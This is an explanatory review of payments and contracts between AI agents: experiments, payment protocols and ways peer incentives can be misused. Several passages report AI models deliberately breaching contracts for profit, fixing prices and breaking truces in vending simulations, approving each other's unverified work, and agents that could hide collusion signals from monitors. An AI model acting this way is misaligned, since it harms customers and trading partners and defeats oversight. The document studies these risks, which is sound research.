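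Some of these breaches were mistakes, but a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. In one case, a Claude supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the number of breaches.

The gains were modest. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 6% more than a program that kept to the contract. As suppliers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude earned 10% to 12% more, while Gemini earned less than the program. A small deposit might therefore have deterred many of the breaches, especially the missed final payments, but the experiment didn't test this.

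The models are not easy to exploit either. When the other side broke the contract from the start, they stopped cooperating in at least 89% of the games where they could respond. Some were slow to stop, and Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 points as a supplier before it did.

A victim who withdraws from a deal imposes a mild sanction and loses little by it. Language models may be less willing to support sanctions when they have to join a system and pay for it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had models play a repeated public goods game in which each could choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Models trained for extended reasoning tended to free-ride even though they could join a group that punished free-riders, while some conventional models maintained high cooperation. *CoopEval* later found that newer models defect in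 one-off games with or without extended reasoning, so switching reasoning off is unlikely to solve the problem.

Instructions had a much larger effect in ContractSim. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games. But the models also earned less. With both instructions, suppliers did substantially worse than the program that kept to its contracts. An owner who cares only about profit would have a reason to leave such instructions out, and a trading partner usually can't see whether an agent has them.

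## What would agents pay with, and where?

In most experiments so far, a payment is a number that software subtracts from one agent's score and adds to another's. Deployed agents would need something of real value to transfer, and a way to transfer it that both agents' owners trust. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to model more realistically how agents would pay and in what settings. When researchers propose shared infrastructure, the foundation prefers that they specify what kind of institution would run it.

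### How do real payments differ from those in the models?

| Usual assumption | What happens in practice | What a realistic model would add |
|---|---|---|
| A unit paid is worth the same to both sides | Fees take part of it, and the recipient may have little use for a credit or a service | A conversion rate and a fee for each transfer |
| Agents can pay any amount | Owners set limits, and deposits tie up money | A cap on each payment and on total spending |
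| Enforcement is free and certain | Someone has to hear complaints and may decide wrongly | A cost for each dispute and a chance of error |
| Everyone sees every action | Meters and logs record only some actions | A signal with known error rates |
| Each agent keeps one identity | An owner can rename an agent or run many copies | A cost of creating an identity, or a credential that ties it to an owner |

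In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a payment works only if more than half of its value reaches the recipient. The recipient loses 1 by cooperating, and the payer gains 2. If the recipient gets only a fraction k of what the payer gives up, the payer has to spend at least 1/k, which is less than 2 only if k is above one half. Ordinary money easily meets this condition. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that processes payments for software agents, charges a tenth of a cent per transaction after a free monthly allowance. Such a fee would cancel the gain only if the cooperation created no more than a tenth of a cent in value.

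Disputes can cost much more. Buying one act of cooperation in this game creates a gain of 1. If one deal in fifty ends in a dispute and each dispute costs 40, disputes cost an average of 0.8 per deal, which leaves the two agents 0.2 to share.

Spending limits can block both useful and harmful payments. An agent that may pay at most 0.9 can't buy cooperation in this game. In the asymmetric version of Chicken, the row player must pledge more than 11 to force the column player to swerve. If the platform accepts only funded pledges, a row player with a limit of 5 can't make that pledge.

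Identity matters because an owner who receives a payment for each agent that holds back could create a hundred agents and collect a hundred payments. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each agent a lasting digital identifier, with cryptographic keys that let others check its signature. Where each person should count only once, the owner might also have to prove that a unique human stands behind the agent. Identity is less important when agents put down deposits, because an agent that forfeits its deposit can't recover the money by changing its name.

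### Why would a payment matter to an agent?

A payment to an agent goes to its owner, and the agent responds only as far as its instructions or training make money count. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which language models buy meals and building work for customers. They told each customer's agent to maximise

utility = value × fit − price,

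where value is what the customer would gain from a suitable order, and fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The agents care about prices because their instructions include them. Even so, one of the smaller models, Qwen3-14b, sometimes made too many purchases without any criteria for choosing among them. Other agents couldn't use prices to steer an agent like that.

An agent that sells something for its user needs to know how much the user values it. Suppose an assistant has reserved three tables for its user, who values each spare table at $4, and another diner would pay $10 for one. Any price between $4 and $10 would benefit both the user and the diner. An assistant told only to keep the best options open would refuse every offer, while one told only to earn money might also sell the last table for $10, even if the user would have paid $30 to keep it. Tomašev and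 colleagues assume that agents will bid for shared resources only with their users' explicit permission, and suggest that higher bids may need separate approval.

A pledge or contract suits a deployed language model better than an unexpected gift, because the model can read the terms before it acts. The recipients in the LIO experiments changed their behaviour by learning from payments over many episodes. A deployed model usually doesn't update its parameters each time it receives money, so an unexpected gift will have little effect unless the model keeps a record of it.

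### Money, credits, services or reputation?

Almost every owner wants money, so an agent paying with it doesn't need to find out what the recipient lacks. But the richest owners could then buy priority every time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider a separate currency for agents, with an equal amount for each user. In their example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation. The one that gives way receives currency from the other and can spend it on a request its user cares about more. Their aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user would prefer another user's purchases and remaining currency to their own. Even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may gain an advantage by bidding more cleverly.

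A separate currency could also protect the wider economy if trading between agents went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in the stock market. But the protection depends on restricting exchange with ordinary money, which makes the currency less useful to anyone who receives it. Agents also have to plan ahead to see why they should accept it. Tomašev and colleagues report that early trials of auctions with such tokens were promising, provided the agents could foresee the consequences of giving way.

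Credits for computing time or data may be easier to deliver, since the payer may control the resource, but their value depends on the recipient. An hour of processor time that costs the payer $2 to provide may be worth $3 to a recipient that is short of capacity and nothing to one with idle processors. Credits that the recipient can resell avoid part of this problem.

Repaying a service with another service depends even more on circumstances. A delivery robot could ask another robot to do a job nearby and promise to do one in return, but it may never be close to the other robot's jobs. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar case in which the first robot instead compensates the second for its time and energy.

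An agent usually loses none of its own reputation when it gives reputation points to a partner, so two agents can praise each other without limit, much as MATE agents can create reward by exchanging tokens. The points have value only if they lead to future business or access. Tomašev and colleagues propose signed credentials, such as a marketplace's confirmation that an agent completed a transaction. A future partner can check that the credential is genuine but still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Reputation therefore seems more useful for choosing whom to deal with than for compensating an agent that has just given something up.

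### How can agents pay today?

As of late 2026, agents can make purchases in several ways. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open-source project that Google created, gives merchants and payment companies proof of what a user authorised. x402 lets software pay for a web request as part of the request. The Agentic Commerce Protocol lets AI agents use a merchant's checkout, and ChatGPT was the first AI platform to adopt it. An escrow contract holds a payment for a set period in case of a dispute.

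| System | Who authorises a payment? | Can it depend on another agent's conduct? | Who settles disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, who approves a purchase or signs limits for the agent | Only if software can check the condition | A body such as the card network, using signed records |
| x402 | The buyer's software, from a funded account | Not directly, though the price can depend on usage | Nobody within the standard payment schemes |
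| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The user, who chooses what to buy | No, it depends on the order | The merchant and its payment provider |
| Escrow contract | The payer, who deposits the money | Yes, if an arbiter can judge the conduct | The arbiter |

AP2 is mainly meant to stop an agent from buying something its user didn't want. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user gives approval through an interface that no language model controls. A user who is present signs the exact order. A user who will be away can sign constraints, and the agent may then sign any order that meets them. The merchant and the payment companies check the constraints with ordinary software.

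Developers can add new kinds of constraint to AP2, so a payment could in principle require proof that another agent had released a reservation. Software would have to check the condition by a fixed procedure, which rules out vague conditions such as considerate driving. The current version covers purchases from merchants and doesn't yet let one shopping agent pass its authority to another. It also leaves dispute procedures to others. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a card network could compare the user's signed approval with the details of a complaint.

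x402 is closer to a payment between peers. An agent requests a resource from a server, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. The agent needs a balance in USDC or a similar digital token, and payments settle in about a second. A service called a facilitator submits the payment but doesn't hold the money, as Cloudflare explains. An assistant could use x402 to sell one of its spare tables, by charging another assistant for a request that releases the reservation.

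The buyer takes most of the risk. Under x402's two main pricing schemes, payments are irreversible, so a buyer gets its money back only if the seller returns it. One of the schemes charges for actual usage up to a maximum that the buyer has approved, but the seller determines the amount. Coinbase therefore recommends spending limits. Its software can cap each payment and the total over a period, and can restrict whom the agent may pay. These limits reduce the buyer's potential losses but don't help it make a seller deliver what it paid for.

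The Agentic Commerce Protocol keeps more of the existing card payment system. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the user has chosen in ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment provider then issues a single-use token with those limits. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* states that the merchant remains responsible for refunds and for chargebacks, in which a customer disputes a card payment.

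Merchants that use the payment company Stripe can choose to collect payment later, according to Stripe's *Handle orders from agents*. This isn't escrow, because the merchant decides when to collect it. The protocol also lets merchants refuse orders from particular agents, which could serve as a mild sanction.

Escrow comes closest to the deposits in earlier sections. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. The payer names a recipient and a refund address, and the contract holds the money for a set period. During that period, an arbiter can return the money to the refund address but can't send it to an address of its own choosing. If the arbiter does nothing, the recipient can collect the money when the period ends.

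Two agents could use such a contract to pay for cooperation, as long as the period allowed enough time to detect a defection. The contract can't judge the evidence, so the agents still depend on the arbiter. Circle points out that a dishonest arbiter could buy goods from the recipient under another name, keep them and approve its own refund. The contract also costs more to use than an ordinary transfer because the recipient has to make a separate withdrawal, so it may be unsuitable for very small payments.

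Another protocol, MPP, reduces the need for disputes by splitting a payment into small parts. According to MPP's *Refunds*, a payer can open a session with a deposit and send a voucher with each request. When the session closes, the payee receives what it has claimed and the rest returns to the payer. An agent could adapt this to pay a peer for each minute of cooperation and stop as soon as the peer defected. If it noticed the defection immediately, it would lose about a minute's payment instead of the whole sum.

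Agents that make thousands of deals would also need a cheap way to settle disputes. Tomašev and colleagues propose using software to detect suspicious transactions, automated judges that can freeze money while they gather evidence, and human experts for the hardest cases. This could keep the average cost low, but it is only a proposal and would depend on records that no agent could alter.

### Why is it harder to pay for restraint?

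These payment systems mainly serve people and agents that want to buy something. A customer who orders a meal can see whether it arrived and can choose another restaurant next time. But when an agent pays a peer not to cause harm, someone has to estimate what the peer would have done without the payment. The payer also can't switch to another seller, because only the agent that causes the harm can stop it. Others may benefit without paying, as in the public goods game.

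Paying agents for restraint is easier if they can turn it into something they can transfer. In the restaurant example, paying an assistant to book fewer tables requires guessing how many it would have booked otherwise. If the payment is for handing over a particular reservation, no guess is needed, because the restaurant's records show who held the table before and after the payment.

Someone still has to decide who owns what at the start. If the restaurant lets each assistant hold only one table, an assistant that wants a second must buy it from another. If there is no limit, the other diners must pay the assistant that booked first, and assistants have a reason to book extra tables to sell. As in Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer, the rules determine who bears the cost.

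### Where could agents pay one another?

There is still little demand for payments between agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals issued with Google DeepMind and other funders, notes that most groups of deployed agents work for a single party. That party can instruct its agents to share. Groups whose agents have different owners are only beginning to emerge.

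Research papers often mention applications without modelling them. Altmann and colleagues, for example, name autonomous driving and smart electricity grids as settings for peer incentives, but they tested DRIVE on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on games about coins and apples. The table shows what a real arrangement would need in four domains.

| Domain | Harm to others | Who would pay | Evidence of compliance | Enforcer |
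|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing and networks | Heavy use delays other users' work | An agent with urgent work | The operator's usage log | The operator of the cluster or network |
| Road traffic | Each vehicle delays others | A vehicle in a hurry, or several together | Position data or roadside sensors | A road authority or navigation company |
| Electricity | Demand at peak times raises costs and can overload the grid | Other customers, directly or through their supplier | Smart-meter readings | The supplier or grid operator |
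| Agent marketplaces | Agents hold tables or rooms that others need | An agent whose user wants the booking | The seller's booking records | The marketplace |

Shared computing and networks are probably the easiest place to begin. Suppose two agents are waiting for the same processor, and the agent in front would lose $2 by swapping places while the one behind would gain $6. If the agent behind pays the one in front between $2 and $6 to swap, both are better off. The software that runs the queue can swap the agents and transfer the money at the same time, so neither has to trust the other and there is little to dispute.

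Existing systems mostly rely on central prices or shared standards. Cloud companies sell discounted capacity that they can take back at short notice, and most internet software sends data more slowly when the network is congested, without being paid to. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which agents bid for computing power and priority. Direct payments between users' agents for a place in the queue still seem to be only proposals.

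In road traffic, the benefits of cooperation often go to several road users at once. Suppose one road user can lose 5 seconds to let three others merge, saving each of them 4 seconds, and all four value their time equally. None of the three would pay enough alone to cover the delay, but together they gain 12 seconds and could easily afford it. They would have to agree almost instantly on how to split the payment, so a navigation company would probably have to calculate and collect their shares automatically. It would also have to refuse deals that broke traffic rules or put others at risk.

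London, Stockholm and Singapore already charge drivers for using busy roads, but the money goes to an authority instead of the drivers who stay off them. Payments between vehicles are mainly a research topic. A central planner can't always solve the problem. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of traffic control in which a planner with direct control of most vehicles couldn't both give every participant a reason to take part and withstand competition. Achieving the highest social welfare in that problem required decentralised competition.

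In many countries, electricity suppliers and grid operators already pay customers to use less power at peak times. These payments show that people and companies will accept money to use less, but the operator designs the scheme and the customers don't pay one another. The operator also has to estimate normal use, because the meter records only actual use. A home that would have used 3 kilowatts but uses 1 should be paid for the 2-kilowatt reduction.

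Tradable limits avoid this estimate. If two homes may each use 2 kilowatts at peak times, and one needs 3 while the other needs only 1, the first can buy the right to the extra kilowatt from the second. The operator then only has to compare each home's meter reading with the rights that home holds. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a small trial of an agent economy on a university campus's energy grid. The campus would suit this because it already has an institution that could set and enforce the limits.

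**Agent marketplaces.** Agents already make real purchases through the protocols above. Coinbase reports that its x402 facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions. That figure doesn't show how many involved autonomous agents, and x402 charges for access to resources, so the figure isn't evidence that agents pay one another to hold back.

Bansal and colleagues' simulation gives some idea of how well language models can act as buyers. The simulated markets had 33 or 100 fictional customers and three times as many fictional businesses. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents received the three businesses that best matched a request, they came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

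In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

Newer models may well choose more carefully, but this weakness would also affect peer payments. If several assistants offered to buy a reservation, the fastest could get it instead of the one whose user valued it most. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them all at once.

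The simulation has no refunds or reviews. Customers' agents can only buy from businesses, so the simulation can't test whether they would pay one another to give way. But Bansal and colleagues designed it so that researchers can add new actions without rebuilding the agents. A useful next experiment would limit the number of tables and let customers' agents sell their reservations to one another.

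## How can peer incentives be misused?

A marketplace that lets assistants sell reservations to one another also gives them a reason to reserve tables that their users don't want. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls peer incentives and opponent shaping "potentially dual-use", meaning that progress on them could leave society worse off overall. It tells applicants to consider the downside risks and won't fund work whose contribution to those risks outweighs its benefits. These methods can be misused because they let one agent change what another does, and the same calculation gives the right payment whether the change helps everyone or only the payer.

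### Getting paid to stop a harm

In extortion, an agent creates or threatens a harm so that it can collect a payment for stopping. Suppose a delivery robot can block a corridor. Each round of blocking lowers its own reward by 1, because it loses time, and lowers a second robot's reward by 5. A selfish robot has no reason to block the corridor unless the second robot pays for a clear path.

| The second robot's rule | The first robot's best response | First robot's average payoff | Second robot's average payoff |
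|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | Never block | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 2 whenever a robot stops blocking | Block every other round | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Pay 2 for every round without blocking | Never block | 2 | −2 |

Paying would make sense if the first robot had real work in the corridor worth 1 per round, because a payment of 2 for leaving would benefit both. But the second robot may not be able to tell real work from a pretext. A LIO agent has the same weakness, because it never estimates what the recipient would have done if nobody had ever paid it.

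Refusing to pay is effective against a robot that blocks only for profit, because the robot loses 1 each time it blocks and gains nothing. It is less effective against an agent that has committed itself to carrying out its threat, as a player does in Chicken by pledging 20.

Paying only for improvements on a baseline can limit extortion, but an agent can inflate a baseline that depends on its own recent behaviour. Suppose an electricity supplier pays $1 for each kilowatt-hour that a home saves at a peak hour, compared with its average use at that hour over the previous ten days. A home that wastes 2 extra kilowatt-hours at that hour on each of those days, at 20 cents each, spends $4 in total and earns $2 more at each peak. It profits if the supplier uses the same baseline for three or more peaks. A baseline measured before the supplier announced the scheme would prevent this, though it would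 become less accurate as households changed.

Property rights can remove the reward for extortion. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) gives the example of a firm that pollutes a river upstream of another firm. As with Coase's rancher and farmer, the rights determine who has to pay. But a right to pollute could attract firms that set up upstream only to collect payments for stopping. In the corridor, a rule that a robot owes 5 for each round of blocking would make threatening to block unprofitable, but someone would have to foresee the harm, observe it and collect the money.

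*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) provides some evidence on how language models respond to threats. In it, one agent used threats to try to win another's approval. When the second agent refused, it usually named the coercion and stated that the coercion had no bearing on the assessment. Many other threats were followed by approval. The approving agents didn't cite the threats as a reason, but the threats may still have had an effect. The attackers wanted approval rather than money, so the results are only weak evidence about whether an agent would pay to spare its owner a loss.

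*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make threats less destructive. If the other side threatens to burn its own banknotes, the agent responds as it would to a threat of real harm. If the other side uses this threat instead of a harmful one and bargaining fails, the agent loses nothing. But the agent is as easy to extort as before.

### Paying a competitor to keep prices high

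Payments that help two agents cooperate can also help them act together against a third party. Suppose two sellers each pay $2 per drink and can charge $4 or $5. At $4 there are 120 customers, and at $5 there are 100. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The sellers' profits are:

| | Seller B charges $5 | Seller B charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A charges $5** | 150, 150 | 0, 240 |
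| **Seller A charges $4** | 240, 0 | 120, 120 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and without payments both sellers charge $4. Suppose each seller pledges to pay the other $130 for charging $5. If the other seller charges $5, a seller gets $150 by charging $5 and $110 by charging $4. If the other seller charges $4, a seller gets $130 by charging $5 and $120 by charging $4. Charging $5 is now the dominant strategy, and the payments cancel when both sellers do it. The pledges also meet Jackson and Wilkie's condition, since without payments a seller gains $90 by undercutting a high price and loses $120 by charging a high price against a low one.

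Together, the sellers gain $60. The 100 customers who still buy pay $100 more in total. If the maximum prices the other 20 would pay are spread evenly between $4 and $5, those customers lose another $10 in total. The pledges therefore reduce the combined welfare of sellers and customers by $50. Researchers who measured only the sellers' payoffs would report a rise in social welfare.

Sellers who meet repeatedly can also keep prices high without payments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which both sellers charge the high price until one of them cheats, after which they charge the competitive price forever. In the example, cheating earns a seller 90 more immediately but costs it 30 in every later round. Cheating is therefore profitable unless the seller values each round at least 75% as much as the one before.

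Fish and colleagues reported in 2025 that language-model sellers raised prices above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues tested how much of this effect remains when the sellers differ, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to consider only the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
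|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less access to price data | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in patience or data, but their sellers couldn't pay one another. A payment can make up for a difference in patience. Suppose seller A values each round at 95% of the one before and seller B at only 60%. Without a payment, B would cheat. If A pays B slightly more than $18 in each round that B charges the high price of $5, B does better by keeping to that price. A is left with almost $132 a round, more than the $120 it would earn at the low price.

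Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high prices alone don't prove that sellers have a working cartel. A cartel lasts only if cheating is unprofitable, so they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and watched how its rival responded. Of nine untrained language-model sellers, only one punished the cut. Others kept prices high by following fixed rules that ignored the market, so a competitor could have profited by undercutting them. Binding payments would worry an antitrust authority because they would make undercutting unprofitable even among agents that never punish it.

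In business simulations by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, models have deliberately formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices with competitors in 9 of 12 runs. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14. Opus 5 offered its rivals discounts on stock if they followed its retail prices, which is effectively a side payment for a high price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

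These cartels were unstable. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, and the victims' appeals to a simulated management had no effect. Real cartels have a similar problem because courts won't enforce price-fixing agreements. An escrow program would pay out without checking whether the agreement was legal, so better commitment technology would remove one of the main obstacles to collusion.

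Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Collusion may also outlast its cause. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that language models that had learned to approve each other's unverified work often kept doing so after the reward stopped.

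### Sending false incentives and ignoring real ones

An agent can also manipulate the incentives themselves. Suppose one agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section but sends the other a reward of 1.1 for cooperating, and this reward exists only as a number in the other agent's training. The recipient learns to cooperate because it gets 1.1 for doing so, compared with 1 if it also defects. The sender's owner then gets 3, and the recipient's owner gets 0.

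*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested such manipulation on simulated robots that used LIO. The robots played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two- and four-player versions of Escape Room, with ten runs for each setting. In one attack, a robot sent the others a constant reward far larger than anything they could earn in the game. The others sometimes completed the task while still exploring, but then cooperation collapsed.

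Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the false reward is so much larger than all the others that the recipients' policies stop changing. But a constant payment doesn't change which action is best in a single step, so the damage must come from how the robots learn. Perhaps small differences between actions are hard to detect among such large numbers, or perhaps it matters that a robot stops receiving payments when it leaves the room.

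In another test, a robot still sent incentives but ignored those it received. It consistently earned more from the game than its partners. In Escape Room, this manipulation changed who gained without reducing the group's total, and the group reached its best total sooner than with ordinary LIO, by 37.5% with two robots and 25% with four. The group may have settled more quickly on who would pull the lever because one robot ignored incentives to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manipulator reached its maximum payoff, which it can get only by defecting while its partner cooperates.

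Two further attacks used actions instead of payments. In one, a robot did nothing, and in the other, it tried to minimise its own reward. The group failed completely when it needed every robot, but still succeeded in a four-robot game that needed only three, two at the lever and one at the door. A spare robot therefore gives some protection, though the owners have to pay for it.

Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest letting robots explore without relying on the exchange of incentives, or having a central unit manage the exchange. Paying incentives in real money would also make the false-reward attack expensive, because the attacker would have to fund every payment, but it wouldn't stop an agent from ignoring payments or lying about whether its partner had cooperated.

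### When one side takes most of the gain

A deal can raise everyone's payoff and still give nearly all the gain to one side. The proposer of a contract has this advantage, and patience gives a similar one. In the standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the first proposer's share is

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ and δ₂ measure how much the proposer and the responder value a deal one round later, compared with a deal now. If δ₁ is 0.95 and δ₂ is 0.8, the proposer gets five sixths. Out of a gain of 12, it takes 10 and leaves 2. A wealthy owner can usually afford to wait longer than one who needs the money today.

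A language-model agent's patience depends partly on its prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analyses 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before subtracting losses from delay. The level of patience set in the prompt had by far the most influence on how the gains were divided, accounting for 90% of the explained variance. An owner can raise this level to seek a larger share, regardless of how much they actually lose from delay. But delay already consumed 21% to 34% of the possible gains, so if all owners choose patient agents, they may waste much of what they are competing for.

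Negotiating skill affects how much an agent gains, too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained mid-sized model captured more than twice as much of the gain as much larger models did. Agents can also lose out by being candid. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who would trade ten oranges for one apple, but who might get the apple for five by seeming less keen.

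Whether this is a misuse is debatable, because the weaker side still does better than it would with no deal, and blocking the deal would hurt it. But after 100 deals like the one above, one owner has gained 1,000 and the other 200, and the richer one can then wait longer and post larger deposits. Doing better than with no deal also means little if one side has made the alternative worse. An agent that expects to lose 5 if it refuses will accept a deal in which it loses 4. Learning agents may not even do better than they would with no deal, as the ordinary learner that LIO underpaid in Escape Room shows.

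### What would safeguards miss?

A payment platform could limit which contracts it accepts. Accepting only funded pledges can block threats like the one in Chicken, but each seller in the pricing example could fund its $130 pledge from its profits. A rule that players may pay only for each other's actions wouldn't stop the sellers either, because their pledges already follow it. The platform could ban payments that depend on prices, but sellers could disguise them, much as Opus 5 offered its payment as a discount on stock. In a single round, capping payments below $90 would prevent the two sellers from sustaining the high price, but the patient seller in the repeated game needs to pay only about $18 per round.

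Rules could instead require agents to disclose their side payments. They must cover promises as well as transfers, because the sellers' pledges cancel out and leave no net payment in their accounts. It may be safer to report payments only to a regulator, since publishing every payment could help sellers check that their partners were keeping to the agreement. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less data about the other's prices.

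Disclosure also doesn't reveal collusion that involves no payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says collusion is easiest to detect when agents discuss it openly, and warns that training agents against a monitor would encourage them to find other methods. They might hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of bids, or simply respond to each other's prices.

Telling the agents not to collude isn't a reliable substitute. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this in a market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Models told only to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average. Those also told to avoid collusion charged 1.90 and earned less, so both customers and sellers were worse off. But Keppo and colleagues found that their models responded to instructions against collusion, so the effect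 probably depends on the model and the wording.

A right to refuse payments and contracts protects agents from deals that would make them worse off, if they can recognise such deals. It can sometimes protect outsiders too. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), secret alliances needed both agents' consent, so a single model that refused could block most of the alliances other models wanted. But if two sellers agree to a deal that harms their customers, the customers can't refuse it. A right to refuse also doesn't stop an extortionist from carrying out a threat. Nor does it guarantee a fair split, because an agent offered 2 out of a total of 12 can only accept the 2 or get nothing.

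Measuring harm to outsiders would at least expose the $110 loss to customers in the pricing example. Tewolde argues that evaluations should identify who benefits from cooperation and who loses. He proposes "mechanism cards", which would document what a payment or contract system requires, what it guarantees and which safety failures testers have observed. Measuring harm to outsiders is probably the most useful of these safeguards against collusion, because it doesn't depend on finding a payment or a message. It requires an estimate of what prices would have been without the arrangement, which is easy to make in a simulation but hard in a real market. It would also miss extortion and unfair deals that harm only an agent taking part, so an evaluation needs to report each agent's payoff separately and compare it with what that agent would have had if nobody could make payments or threats.
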